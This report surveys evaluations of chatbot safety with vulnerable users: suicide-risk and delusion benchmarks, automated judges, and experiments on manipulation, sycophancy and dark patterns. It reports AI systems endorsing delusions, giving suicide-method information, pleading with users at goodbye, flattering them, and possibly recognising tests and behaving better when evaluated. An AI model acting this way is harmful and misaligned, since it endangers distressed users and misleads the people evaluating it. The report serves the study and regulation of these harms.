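On one reading of this history, regulators waited too long. Facebook spread through American colleges in 2004 and 2005, but it was 2022 before a study used the timing of its arrival to show that it had worsened students' mental health. By then, a generation had grown up with social media while researchers argued over correlations, and the product had changed so much that Allcott and Gentzkow's team doubts whether the result still applies. People who hold this view think companies should have had to test their products from the start, and that a modest risk to millions of children justified action before anyone had proved that social media caused harm.

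The other reading is that governments acted on weak evidence. Haidt's *Why Some Researchers Think I'm Wrong About Social Media and Mental Illness* lists several critics who regard him as an alarmist. Odgers warned in 2024 that blaming social media could distract from the real causes of young people's distress, and that age limits were unlikely to work and might backfire. The first Australian results are consistent with her doubt that age limits would work, but they don't yet show whether better enforcement would help or whether the law has made anything worse.

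Each reading is right about a different decision. The evidence on average effects was too weak to predict what a general age limit would achieve. But companies could have tested particular features, such as autoplay or late-night notifications, many years ago by switching them off for a random group of users and measuring sleep and mood. Regulators could have required such tests without knowing what caused the rise in teenage depression. Wrongly removing a feature also does less harm than wrongly imposing an age limit, because a company can restore the feature within a day, whereas an age limit may cut some teenagers off from people who support them. For chatbots, this favours early tests of specific features, such as pleading with users to stay, over waiting to find out whether chatbots in general are harmful.

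### Where chatbots differ

Chatbots are easier to test than social media in one respect. On Instagram, other people write most of the posts, and an algorithm selects different ones for each user, so a tester who opens a new account will not see what a depressed 14-year-old sees after two years of use. When a girl develops an eating disorder, it is hard to separate the effects of the platform's design from those of her friends, the people she follows and the photographs she posts.

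A chatbot's replies come from the company's own product. A tester can send it the same message 1,000 times, saying she has stopped eating, and count how often it encourages her to continue. If the company changes the model, she can repeat the test the same day. Researchers can also change one quality of a chatbot and keep the rest the same, as Kirk and colleagues did with warmth, whereas the economists could only remove people's access to Facebook or Instagram entirely.

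The advantage is smaller for products that remember their users. After six months, a companion chatbot's replies depend partly on what its user has told it, so a new test account will not reproduce them. Researchers also cannot tell from the replies alone how they affect the user.

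## Tests with simulated users and automated judges

Researchers use language models to test how a chatbot responds to people in distress. A simulated user plays the person in distress, and an automated judge scores the chatbot's replies against written criteria, called a rubric. People can do both jobs, but playing a suicidal user in hundreds of conversations is slow and upsetting, and the company may have updated the chatbot before they finish. Tests with simulated users put no human participants at risk, so a company can run them before release.

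### A suicide-risk test, step by step

VERA-MH is a public test of how chatbots respond to users who may be suicidal. Spring Health, a mental health company with its own AI product, developed it. Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) describe the current version in *VERA-MH*.

The test starts with 100 user profiles: 30 at high risk of suicide, 30 at medium risk, 30 at low risk and 10 at no risk, included to check for false alarms. The developers randomly assigned each profile other features, such as social isolation, a recent trigger and how openly the person talks about suicidal thoughts. An invented example is Martin, who is 52, recently divorced, at high risk and reluctant to say so.

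A language model plays Martin for up to 30 turns. He might begin by saying he can't sleep, and mention several messages later that he has given away his fishing gear. The model writes his messages during the conversation, so they depend on the chatbot's replies. In early versions, the simulated users wrote polished paragraphs and thanked the chatbot profusely. The developers now instruct them to write as the person they are playing would, and to leave if the chatbot has nothing more to offer. Many do leave, in apparent frustration.

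The judge then reads the transcript and answers up to 35 questions, most of them yes or no. They cover five topics: whether the chatbot noticed a possible risk, asked about it, guided the user to human help, was supportive, and respected the limits of an AI. Questions about the most serious failures come first. If the chatbot answered Martin's remark about his fishing gear with tips on decluttering, the judge would rate its detection of risk "High Potential for Harm" and go on to the next topic. The judge rates a topic "Best Practice" only if it gets through all the questions without finding a failure. It rates a lesser failure "Suboptimal but Low Potential for Harm" and a topic that did not arise "Not Relevant".

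Finally, the tester runs two conversations per profile and works out how often the chatbot received each of the four ratings on each of the five topics. The resulting table of 20 percentages shows where a chatbot fails but makes it hard to rank chatbots. Testing one provider's model costs about $220.

*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) checked an earlier version of the test in February 2026, using ten profiles and 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3. The judge found a high potential for harm in half of the conversations because the chatbot never established whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was in danger. Outright dangerous replies were much rarer, though the chatbot gave information about possible suicide methods in two conversations.

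*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), which uses a quite different design, also found that chatbots do too little once they have noticed a crisis. Clinicians wrote the user's side of 718 short conversations in advance, with a separate checklist for each. The best of 25 models met 88.4% of the criteria, weighted by importance, and the median model met 71.4%. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it still missed at least one recommended step, such as naming a specific crisis service, though in most of those conversations it did offer some route to human help. Because the user's messages are fixed, every model receives the same ones, but they cannot change in response to a bad reply.

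A high total score can hide a chatbot's failure to explore risk, which means asking the questions needed to understand the danger. In *K-Bench*, Vowels, Vowels and colleagues (2026) tested 125 model configurations on 200 simulated cases, which also covered self-harm, domestic violence and substance misuse. Overall scores ranged from 81 to 99 out of 100, but scores for exploring risk ranged from 22 to 93. A regulator that set a minimum only for the overall score could pass a chatbot that asks a suicidal user almost nothing about their risk.

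### Delusions

Delusions are harder to simulate because they often develop over long conversations full of personal detail. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) therefore replays real transcripts instead of using simulated users. It uses 589 excerpts of up to 20 messages, taken from the transcripts of 18 people who reported delusions or other psychological harm linked to their chatbot use. For each user message, the tested model is given the original conversation up to that point and writes the next reply. A judge scores that reply, and the test then continues with the original chatbot's reply, so every model is tested on the same history.

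The judge checks for 16 behaviours. This table shows how often some of the models displayed three of them, as a percentage of replies in excerpts chosen to show each behaviour. For the third behaviour, a higher percentage is better.

| Model | Endorses the delusion | Expresses romantic interest | Discourages self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2 | 21.1 | 70.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3 | 31.1 | 47.4 |
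| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1 | 59.2 | 37.4 |
| GPT-4o | 36.7 | 50.0 | 30.0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3 | 71.9 | 37.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.0 | 10.7 | 5.7 |
| Original chatbot | 85.4 | 90.8 | 28.0 |

Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, rarely endorsed delusions, but it also almost never discouraged self-harm. GPT-4o endorsed delusions twice as often as the older GPT-4 Turbo, although the newer GPT-5.4 almost never did. The percentages do not measure how often these behaviours occur in ordinary use, because the researchers picked excerpts in which the original chatbot had behaved badly. A safer model might also have kept the conversation from reaching that point.

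People with delusions are often distressed too, so it can be unclear whether a chatbot is handling the delusion or the distress badly. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by simulating each of 30 users in two versions. In both versions, the user moves over 16 turns from casual chat through mild and moderate distress to talk of self-harm or of harming others. The user also has a delusion in only one version, for example that the AI is a god.

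When the user was deluded, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 endorsed the false belief to some degree in fewer than 5% of replies. Llama-3.3-70B did so in 41%, and three smaller models in 53% to 61%. The models recognised distress about equally often whether or not the user was deluded, but they directed deluded users to help up to 4.5 times less often. Instructing a model to assess the user's distress before replying did not solve the problem. Instructing it to check for delusions and plan its response accordingly helped, but did not fully solve it. A company that tested its chatbot only on distressed users without delusions could therefore miss a serious failure.

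### Relationships and reliance

*When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) audited how GPT-4.1, Character.AI and Replika respond to vulnerable users, using about 47,000 turns of real conversations. A language model sorted each user message into one of five states, such as inner distress, and each reply into one of seven types, such as advice, a follow-up question or pushback. The researchers then used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the preferences that best explain a series of choices, to estimate how likely each chatbot was to give each type of reply in each state.

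When users expressed inner distress, GPT-4.1 was 30 percentage points more likely than Replika to offer advice or other practical support. Replika more often asked questions and expressed care. Some of this difference may come from the users, because the GPT-4.1 conversations took place in a controlled study, while Replika users donated their own chats. GPT-4.1's change over time is more informative. Over four weeks of conversations with the same people, it asked distressed users fewer and fewer follow-up questions, which a single-conversation test would miss.

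Researchers can also use language models to look for signs of dependence in what users write. Nguyen and colleagues found that, with the best set-up they tried, open models could satisfactorily detect 12 of the 14 behaviours linked to overreliance. Because these are user behaviours, such as repeatedly seeking support, running the detector on a simulated conversation would mostly measure how the tester had told the simulated user to behave. The detector is therefore better suited to monitoring after release.

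Before release, a tester can only check whether the chatbot encourages dependence. Rein and colleagues examined 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each, in which people tried to provoke one model into failing. Annotators reported emotional dependency in ten of them. This shows that such failures are possible in long conversations, but not how common they are.

### How well judges agree with people

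Two raters can agree often just by chance, especially if most replies are harmless. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a clinician and an automated judge each mark 10 of 100 replies as harmful, but only five replies are on both lists. They agree on 90 replies: the five that both mark as harmful and the 85 that neither does. If each had picked 10 replies at random, both would have said "harmful" 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and "harmless" 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), so chance agreement is 82%. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If each had marked 50 replies as harmful and they had still agreed on 90, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.80. Raw agreement is 90% in both cases, but in the first the judge misses half of the replies that the clinician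 considers harmful.

Raw agreement can make a judge look better than it is when nearly every reply passes. Vowels and colleagues report that their judge matched the clinicians' consensus on 94.2% of items, and on 100% of those about clinical judgement. But the models averaged 99.8 out of 100 on clinical judgement, so a judge that passed every reply might have matched the clinicians almost as often on those items.

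*Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (Reese, Haimes and colleagues, April 2026) tested automated judges on replies to users with psychosis. The researchers adapted clinical case descriptions into 16 messages and collected replies to each from four models. They worked with psychologists and psychiatrists to write seven yes-or-no criteria, including whether the reply labels the user as delusional, validates the delusion, expands on it, challenges it or fails to suggest professional help.

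Two people rated all 64 replies on the seven criteria, agreeing with each other at a kappa of 0.80, and settled their disagreements by discussion. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with their consensus ratings at a kappa of 0.75, a Qwen model at 0.68 and Kimi K2 at 0.56. A majority vote of the three models reached 0.74, so adding the two weaker judges did not improve on the best one. Clinicians helped write the criteria, but the models' kappas measure agreement with only two raters, on single replies to 16 messages.

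The next table compares judges from several tests. Some of the figures are Krippendorff's alpha, a similar statistic that also works for more than two raters.

| Test | Agreement among people | Agreement of judge with people |
|---|---|---|
| Bentley and colleagues, suicide risk | 0.77 | 0.81 with the clinicians' consensus |
| Rein and colleagues, suicide and self-harm | 0.64 | 0.73 with individual clinicians |
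| Reese and colleagues, psychosis | 0.80 | 0.56 to 0.75 |
| Aquilina and colleagues, safety | 0.77 to 0.88 | 0.72 to 0.82 |
| Aquilina and colleagues, empathy | 0.27 to 0.49 | 0.31 to 0.55 |
| Chu and colleagues, type of message | 0.66 | 0.59 and 0.70 |

The 0.81 for suicide risk is the judge's agreement with the clinicians' consensus, which is easier to agree with than a single clinician because it cancels out some individual errors. The figure therefore does not show that the judge is more reliable than a clinician. When Bentley and colleagues treated the judge as one more rater, agreement was 0.76, practically the same as among the clinicians alone. The clinicians all worked for Spring Health and had trained together on the rubric, so outsiders might agree less.

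The average also obscures errors that matter for safety. Each judge model missed between 15% and 23% of the clinicians' consensus ratings of "High Potential for Harm". When clinicians disagreed with each other, the most common split was also between "Best Practice" and "High Potential for Harm".

Weaker judges are still useful for detecting large differences. The judge in DelusionEval had a kappa of only about 0.51 with human raters in earlier tests, but its errors are unlikely to explain why Grok 4.20 endorsed delusions in 62% of replies and GPT-5.4 in 1%. They could easily explain a gap of three percentage points. A regulator also should not base a rule on empathy scores, since even people barely agree on them.

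A judge can also apply a rubric faithfully when the rubric is disputed. VERA-MH counts offering coping strategies as good practice, while Reese and colleagues treat any actionable advice in a reply as a risk. A chatbot that suggests a breathing exercise to a frightened user who hears voices and is suicidal could gain credit on the first test and lose it on the second.

### Do simulated users resemble real ones?

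Bentley and colleagues asked clinicians to rate the realism of their simulated users from 1 to 5. The median was 4 for how the users presented their problems but 3 for how they communicated, partly because they repeated themselves. The developers have since given the simulated users a memory of what they have already said.

The simulated users also did not always follow their profiles. The clinicians' ratings matched the intended level of suicide risk 72% of the time, and most of the mismatched ratings were lower than intended. Their ratings matched the intended level of openness only 37% of the time. This poor match on openness is a serious weakness, because people who hide their suicidal thoughts are the hardest for a chatbot to recognise, and a tester cannot be sure the test includes enough of them. None of the profiles in that version described a user under 18.

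Vowels and colleagues compared simulated messages with those of real people in 50 voice conversations with an AI called Amanda. They found substantial overlap on a statistical measure of similarity in meaning and wording. But the original studies had excluded people at risk, so the comparison covered only simulated users who were not at risk. The result supports the realism of simulated everyday complaints, such as those about a partner, but not of simulated suicidal crises. Researchers could fill this gap by comparing simulated crises with real ones from companies' logs.

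### Repeated runs and longer conversations

Automated judges are very consistent when they score the same transcripts again. Bentley and colleagues ran each of four judges five times and found agreement of 0.92 to 0.98. Repeating a whole test adds variation because the conversations are new. *AgentPersonaBench* (2026), which tests how well language models play assigned people on tasks outside mental health, ran two models three times each. Each model's overall pass rate differed by at most 4.7 percentage points between runs, but runs gave the same result on individual tasks only 74% to 92% of the time. A regulator can therefore rely more on a chatbot's overall score than on its failure in one scenario.

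Chance still limits the precision of an overall failure rate. If a chatbot fails 12% of the 200 conversations in VERA-MH, the 95% confidence interval is about 7.5% to 16.5%, even if the conversations are independent.

Rare failures are a bigger problem because a small test can miss them. VERA-MH has 180 conversations with users at some risk. Even if a chatbot gives no dangerous reply in any of them, its true failure rate could be as high as 1.7%. Bentley and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 1.2 million people a week express suicidal plans or intent to ChatGPT. At that rate, roughly 20,000 people could receive a dangerous reply each week. Lowering the limit to 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 conversations without a failure, which would cost less than $4,000 at current prices. Cost therefore doesn't justify a small test, but the extra conversations should include new profiles,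 not just repeat the same 100.

Scores also tend to get worse in longer conversations. When Moore and colleagues added 350 earlier messages from the same conversation before their excerpts, the share of replies in which GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Most tests are much shorter. Aquilina and colleagues used 16 turns, Vowels and colleagues used up to 20, and VERA-MH used up to 30. VERA-MH also starts each conversation without any memory of earlier ones.

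Most of these tests also examine the bare model, not the product people use. An app may add instructions, memory or a pop-up with a crisis line. When Moore and colleagues reran GPT-4o on conversations that had mostly taken place with GPT-4o, it showed delusional behaviours in 50% of replies, compared with 86% in the originals. They had selected the worst excerpts, so a drop was expected, but missing memory or instructions may also have made the model look safer than the product was. A regulator should have the finished product tested, including its memory.

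### Training to the test

Spring Health reports that its own AI first scored 76 on VERA-MH, and that its staff raised the score to 82 after using the results to find weaknesses. The product may well have become safer, but it could also have adapted to this particular test, since the profiles and questions are public. Distinguishing between these explanations would require testing the product with new profiles.

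Belli and colleagues acknowledge this risk. The simulated users improvise, so a developer cannot simply train a model to memorise the right replies, but the developer can tune the model to the 100 profiles. Unless an independent party runs the test, the developer can also run it several times and publish the best result.

Vowels and colleagues keep their simulated users' instructions, scoring examples and transcripts private. Rein and colleagues publish half of their conversations and hold back the other half, so a model that does much better on the public half was probably trained on it. But a company that fails a secret test can object that it cannot check the result. And if the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer receives the private questions during testing. A regulator could publish the rubric but replace the user profiles every year.

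### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave better in a test than in real use if it can tell the two apart. Models sometimes generate text during tests stating that the conversation may be a test. Such statements alone do not prove that a model behaves differently, but if models can often detect tests, a good score is weaker evidence of how they treat real users.

Mental health tests can also contain clues that they are tests. Simulated users may repeat themselves or move from small talk to suicidal thoughts on a predictable schedule. Tests based on real transcripts can contain clues too. To protect the participants in DelusionEval, Moore and colleagues replaced names with invented full names, sometimes with professional titles, which look odd in a casual chat. Researchers could measure the effect of such clues by running the same conversations with and without them. If a chatbot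 discouraged self-harm much less often without the clues, its original score would have been too favourable.

### Scores and harm in people

Nobody has yet shown that a score on any of these tests predicts harm in people. Vowels and colleagues say they measured whether conversations follow a rubric, not whether users seek help or feel better. Bentley and colleagues do not yet know whether their results apply to real users, and Moore and colleagues warn that a good result on their test does not mean a model is clinically safe.

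Kirk and colleagues have come closest to linking an automated judge's scores to effects on people. Their trial linked a scale of warmth to attachment in people, and they used the judge to place other models on that scale. For suicide risk, a company could randomly assign half its users to a version of its chatbot that scores higher on VERA-MH. Suicide attempts would be too rare to compare, but the company could count how many users in each group contacted a crisis service after the chatbot suggested one.

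## Measuring manipulation

Manipulation is harder to measure with a questionnaire than depression or loneliness. People usually know when they are depressed or lonely, but someone manipulated by a chatbot may believe that her decision was entirely her own. To identify manipulation, an outsider has to judge whether the chatbot influenced her by unfair means and estimate what she would have done otherwise.

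Experts disagree about which ways of influencing people are unfair. Krook (2025) points out in *Manipulation and the AI Act* that the definition of manipulation varies by field. In medicine, it can mean obtaining a patient's consent by deceit, and in finance it can mean inducing people to trade a stock at an artificially inflated price. Both involve trickery, but a chatbot can play on guilt without saying anything false. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), therefore defines manipulation more broadly, as influence that gets around or weakens a person's ability to reason. Rational persuasion, by contrast, offers facts and arguments that the person can weigh. The boundary between the two is still blurred. For example, a chatbot that tells a user it has one more thing to say is exploiting curiosity, as a novelist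 does by ending a chapter on a cliffhanger.

### Tactics, effects and harms

A manipulative tactic, a change in what someone believes or does, and a resulting harm are separate, and each can occur without the others. Suppose Maya has an exam in the morning and says goodnight to her companion app at 11 p.m.

| What happens | Tactic | Changed behaviour | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The app replies "You're leaving already?" Maya logs off anyway and sleeps well. | Yes | No | No |
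| The app says goodnight and mentions tonight's meteor shower. Maya stays up for 20 minutes to watch it and is fine the next day. | No | Yes | No |
| The app says goodnight. Maya logs off as planned, but she lies awake missing it and fails the exam. | No | No | Yes |
| The app pleads with Maya until 3 a.m., and she sleeps through the exam. | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Akbulut and colleagues would count the first case as harmful too. They call it "process harm", because the tactic disrespects Maya's autonomy even when it fails. They use "outcome harm" for a change in belief or behaviour that leaves her worse off. The EU AI Act's ban on manipulation applies only to something like the last case.

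### Replies to a goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, then the researchers sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now" and saved the app's reply. They collected 1,200 replies, 200 from each app. Two of the researchers sorted the replies by tactic, with almost perfect agreement.

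Of the 1,000 replies from five of the apps, 37.4% were manipulative. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, gave no manipulative replies, and including it would lower the overall rate to 31%. With 200 replies per app, chance could easily explain the gap between Replika and Character.AI, but not the gap between Talkie and Chai.

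A test based on farewells misses the many conversations in which users never say goodbye. In three sets of conversations between people and chatbots, only 11.5% to 23.2% contained a farewell, although the share rose above half in the longest conversations.

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the tactics work by having 1,161 American adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then send a farewell. Each person received one of six replies at random and could leave at once or continue for up to ten minutes. The second column below shows how common each tactic was among the manipulative replies in the app test.

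| Reply to the farewell | Share of manipulative replies | Average time before leaving | Further messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | – | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Hints at something the user will miss | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| "Grabs" the user's arm | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Presses the user for an answer | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
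| Says it needs the user | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

All five tactics kept people longer than the neutral goodbye did. The most common one was among the least effective, so counting tactics would give a poor estimate of how well an app keeps users from leaving. The abstract's claim that the tactics raised engagement "by up to 14×" most closely matches the increase in the number of messages. Time spent rose about sixfold at most, an average delay of 82 seconds.

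People who stayed had not necessarily changed their minds about leaving. The researchers read 250 conversations in which the participant had sent at least one more message, and in 75.4% of them the participant repeated that they were leaving. Many were just being polite. Others pushed back, including one who wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". Participants' ratings of their feelings suggested that curiosity and anger, rather than enjoyment, kept them talking.

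One weakness of the experiment is that it compares "Goodbye and take care", which closes a conversation, with "I want to say one more thing", which opens a new one. A harmless question, such as whether the user needed anything else, might also have kept people for a minute. Testing such a question too would show how much of the delay comes from manipulation.

A regulator could not rely on complaints to find the most effective tactic. In another experiment, 1,137 people each read one of the exchanges and rated it. The needy and restraining replies made readers more inclined to quit the app and to warn others about it. The reply hinting that they would miss something did neither, although readers recognised it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye.

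### Advice that flatters

Sycophancy is harder to spot than pleading because it feels like good advice. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. The researchers had selected posts for which the human endorsement rate was zero, so every endorsement by a model counted as excessive, even if it was justified.

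They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their actions. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a sycophantic or a critical model for eight turns. The table shows how much higher or lower the group that received sycophantic replies scored than the other group, on scales from 1 to 7.

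| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or machine-like style | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The letters people wrote to the other person in the dispute also differed. Of those who had received criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery. One possible reason is that the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

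Participants nevertheless preferred the sycophantic replies, rating them 9% to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the model more and were 13% more willing to return to it. A company that chose between the two versions by user ratings would therefore pick the one that made people less willing to apologise. Telling participants that a reply came from an AI lowered their trust in it but did not reduce its influence, so requiring companies to tell users they are talking to a machine would probably not help.

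The experiments had no neutral condition because readers often took "neutral" replies as approval. The results therefore can't separate how much flattery made people stubborn from how much criticism made them apologetic. Nobody knew who was in the right in the real conflicts, and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The "dependence" in the paper's title is based on trust and a stated willingness to return after one session, which is much weaker than the loss of control that dependence scales are designed to measure.

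### Google DeepMind's trials

Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro in nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The studies covered public policy, investments and health supplements. Participants rated their opinion from 0 to 100, then either discussed the topic with the model for at least five turns or read cards that argued for one side. Google DeepMind included results from this method in the model's published documentation.

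The model always had a hidden goal, such as turning people against a policy. In one version the researchers also told it to use manipulative tactics, while in the other they instead told it not to deceive anyone. Afterwards they recorded whether participants' opinions had changed and whether participants would act on them, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a £3 bonus.

In the policy studies, an automated judge searched the replies for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt, appeals to fear and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the version instructed to manipulate and 8.8% of replies from the other. Both versions influenced people more than the cards did, but their influence did not differ significantly, even though one used the tactics more than three times as often.

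The results on other topics were less clear. The version instructed to manipulate was better at strengthening people's existing views on investments and at getting them to switch supplements. But the researchers did not count tactics in those studies, because they had validated the judge only on policy conversations. The finding that the frequency of tactics does not predict influence therefore comes only from policy conversations.

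Some tactics may backfire. In the policy conversations, appeals to guilt or fear were associated with less change in people's beliefs and behaviour, while disparaging other groups and raising doubts about the person's surroundings were associated with more change in beliefs. These are only correlations, and the model may have used guilt when someone was already resisting. But the farewell experiment found a similar pattern, with the needy reply delaying people least.

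A regulator could reuse this design with two changes. The first is to add a third version of the model that argues the same case openly and honestly. This would help isolate manipulation, because the comparison with cards measures all persuasion, including good arguments that people would be glad to have heard. The second is to add new scenarios, since Akbulut and colleagues did not test companionship, romance or mental health. The regulator also could not assume that results carry over between countries, because participants in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons.

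### Benchmarks of dark patterns

A dark pattern is a design feature that steers users against their own interests, such as a subscription that takes one click to start and a phone call to cancel. Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) adapted the idea to chatbots in *DarkBench*, a set of 660 prompts designed to provoke six kinds of dark pattern. They ran the prompts on 14 models, all since replaced by newer ones, and used three automated judges to score the replies. On average, 48% of replies contained the dark pattern the prompt targeted, and rates for individual models ranged from 30% to 61%.

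The 48% figure does not measure how often chatbots manipulate people in ordinary use. The researchers wrote the prompts to bring out bad behaviour, and each test was a single prompt and reply. One of the six categories is harmful content, such as a story that someone could use as misinformation, and producing it may not manipulate the user. The "user retention" category covers attempts to build a false friendship, so a model could score well on it and still plead with users who say goodbye.

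The same label, sycophancy, can also cover different behaviour. DarkBench looked for dishonesty that reinforces a user's opinions and found it in 13% of replies. Cheng and colleagues looked for approval of what the user had done, and found that models sided with the user in about half of the cases where other people had judged the user to be in the wrong. As with dependence scales, a company could choose whichever definition suited it.

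Like the tests with simulated users, DarkBench is quick enough to use before release, but its scores do not show whether the behaviour influences anyone.

### Noticing a tactic and resisting it

Asking users whether a chatbot has manipulated them would miss most cases. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026) had 150 people plan a trip and research a work presentation with a chatbot that followed a script of dark patterns. Participants could flag anything manipulative, but 80% never flagged a dark pattern. They flagged 4% of sycophantic messages and followed 77% of the accompanying recommendations. They flagged messages in which the chatbot posed as a person more often (14%), but still followed 73% of the recommendations that came with them.

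People who received no warnings followed 71.7% of the recommendations overall. That figure doesn't measure manipulation, because every chatbot in the experiment used dark patterns and people often follow ordinary advice too. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a national trial with 6,474 participants in which up to 79% followed a chatbot's advice after one 20-minute conversation.

The effect of warnings is more informative. When a separate program pointed out each dark pattern as it occurred, people followed only 53.7% of the recommendations, so about 18 in every 100 choices depended on the warning. The warnings might have put people off good advice too, which researchers could check by attaching some of them to harmless recommendations. The result also needs repeating because each group had only about 30 people.

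### Evidence for a legal ban

Under Article 5 of the AI Act, an authority needs evidence of a manipulative technique, a material distortion of behaviour and likely significant harm. Counts of tactics can support the first. The authority may not need to prove what the company wanted. According to the law firm DLA Piper's (2025) summary of the European Commission's draft guidelines, no human needs to have intended to deceive anyone. An audit that found pleading in 59% of an app's farewells would then be useful evidence even if nobody at the company had asked for the pleading. Courts could still take a different view, because the guidelines are not binding, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur notes in *Prohibited practices*.

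A technique causes material distortion if it appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. Randomised experiments are the best way to measure this, because the comparison group shows what people would otherwise have done. The letters in the sycophancy experiments are a good model because they record what people wrote, not just how they felt. The extra time users stayed in the farewell experiment is strong evidence that the chatbot's replies changed their behaviour, but an authority might struggle to call this a distorted decision when most users who responded said again that they were leaving. Comparing users with and without warnings could show whether a choice was informed. Benchmark scores alone would not be enough, because the frequency of manipulative tactics predicted influence poorly in the policy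 studies.

None of these studies measured significant harm, and for ethical reasons researchers cannot deliberately cause it. Akbulut and colleagues kept the stakes to small sums of money, and Cheng and colleagues also designed their experiments to minimise risk. But the law does not require an authority to wait for harm. According to Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), the guidelines require a plausible or reasonably likely causal link between the distortion and the harm. To establish such a link, an authority could combine an experiment showing that a tactic keeps people up at night with medical research on the effects of lost sleep.

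The size of the effect would still matter. A delay of 82 seconds every night adds up to about eight hours a year, which few people would call significant harm. The farewell experiment stopped everyone after ten minutes, so it could not detect users whom an app keeps awake for hours.

### Influence over months

Most of these experiments ended within a single session. *When LLMs Manipulate* (Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues, 2026) followed 120 people for a week after exposing them to appeals to authority, urgency and popular opinion. It reports that some of the influence lasted all week, and that people recovered 28% more slowly after three or more manipulative exchanges. This evidence is weak because the researchers built their own composite scores and estimated recovery partly from a mathematical model. The paper also gives the correlation between the intensity of manipulation and its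 effect as 0.71 in one place and 0.90 in another, without explaining the difference.

Nobody knows whether the tactics become stronger or weaker with repetition. Users might learn to ignore a companion that always says it has more to tell them. De Freitas (2026), in a talk also titled *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, reports that curiosity is less likely to keep people in a conversation when they perceive manipulative intent. But guilt might work better on someone who has confided in the same companion for a year than on a new user after 15 minutes. The app test could not have detected this, because the researchers started every conversation with a new account or a fresh chat.

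Slow influence may also involve no single message that anyone would call manipulative. Krook argues that the AI Act covers harms that accumulate but is unlikely to prevent those that arise from months or years of seemingly insignificant conversations. For example, a man might complain to a chatbot about his friends every week. Each time, it agrees that he deserved better, and he becomes slightly less inclined to call them and make up, until after a year he has no friends left.

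A six-month randomised trial of a less sycophantic version of the chatbot could test for this. The researchers would need to question users' friends as well as the users themselves, because people whose chatbot always agrees with them may sincerely report that others were to blame for all their quarrels.

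## Conversation logs and reports of harm

A company's conversation logs record influence that builds up over months. Companies can search these logs for signs of delusion, suicidal planning or dependence, and the largest have enough users to count signs that appear in one person in a thousand. Support groups and doctors also collect accounts of people whom chatbots seem to have harmed. Nearly all of this evidence comes after release, so it is mainly useful for post-market monitoring.

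### From conversations to a rate

A company first defines the signs of harm. For emotional reliance, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes the sign as exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of real relationships, wellbeing or obligations. A language model then uses the definition to classify real conversations. Clinicians should check the classifier by labeling some of the same conversations without seeing its labels. The company then divides the number of users with the sign by the number of active users.

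OpenAI published these estimates for ChatGPT in October 2025:

| Possible sign | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% (explicit signs) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs, including suicidal thoughts) |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The 0.15% for suicidal planning corresponds to the 1.2 million people a week that Bentley and colleagues cited. Some users show more than one sign, so adding the rows would count some people more than once.

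A weekly rate also doesn't determine the yearly rate. The share of users who show suicidal signs over a year could be anywhere from 0.15%, if the same people show them every week, to nearly 8%, if different people do each week.

These rates measure distress among users, whether or not ChatGPT caused it. About one in twenty American adults seriously considers suicide in a given year, according to the US government's National Survey on Drug Use and Health, so many of these users would have been suicidal even without a chatbot.

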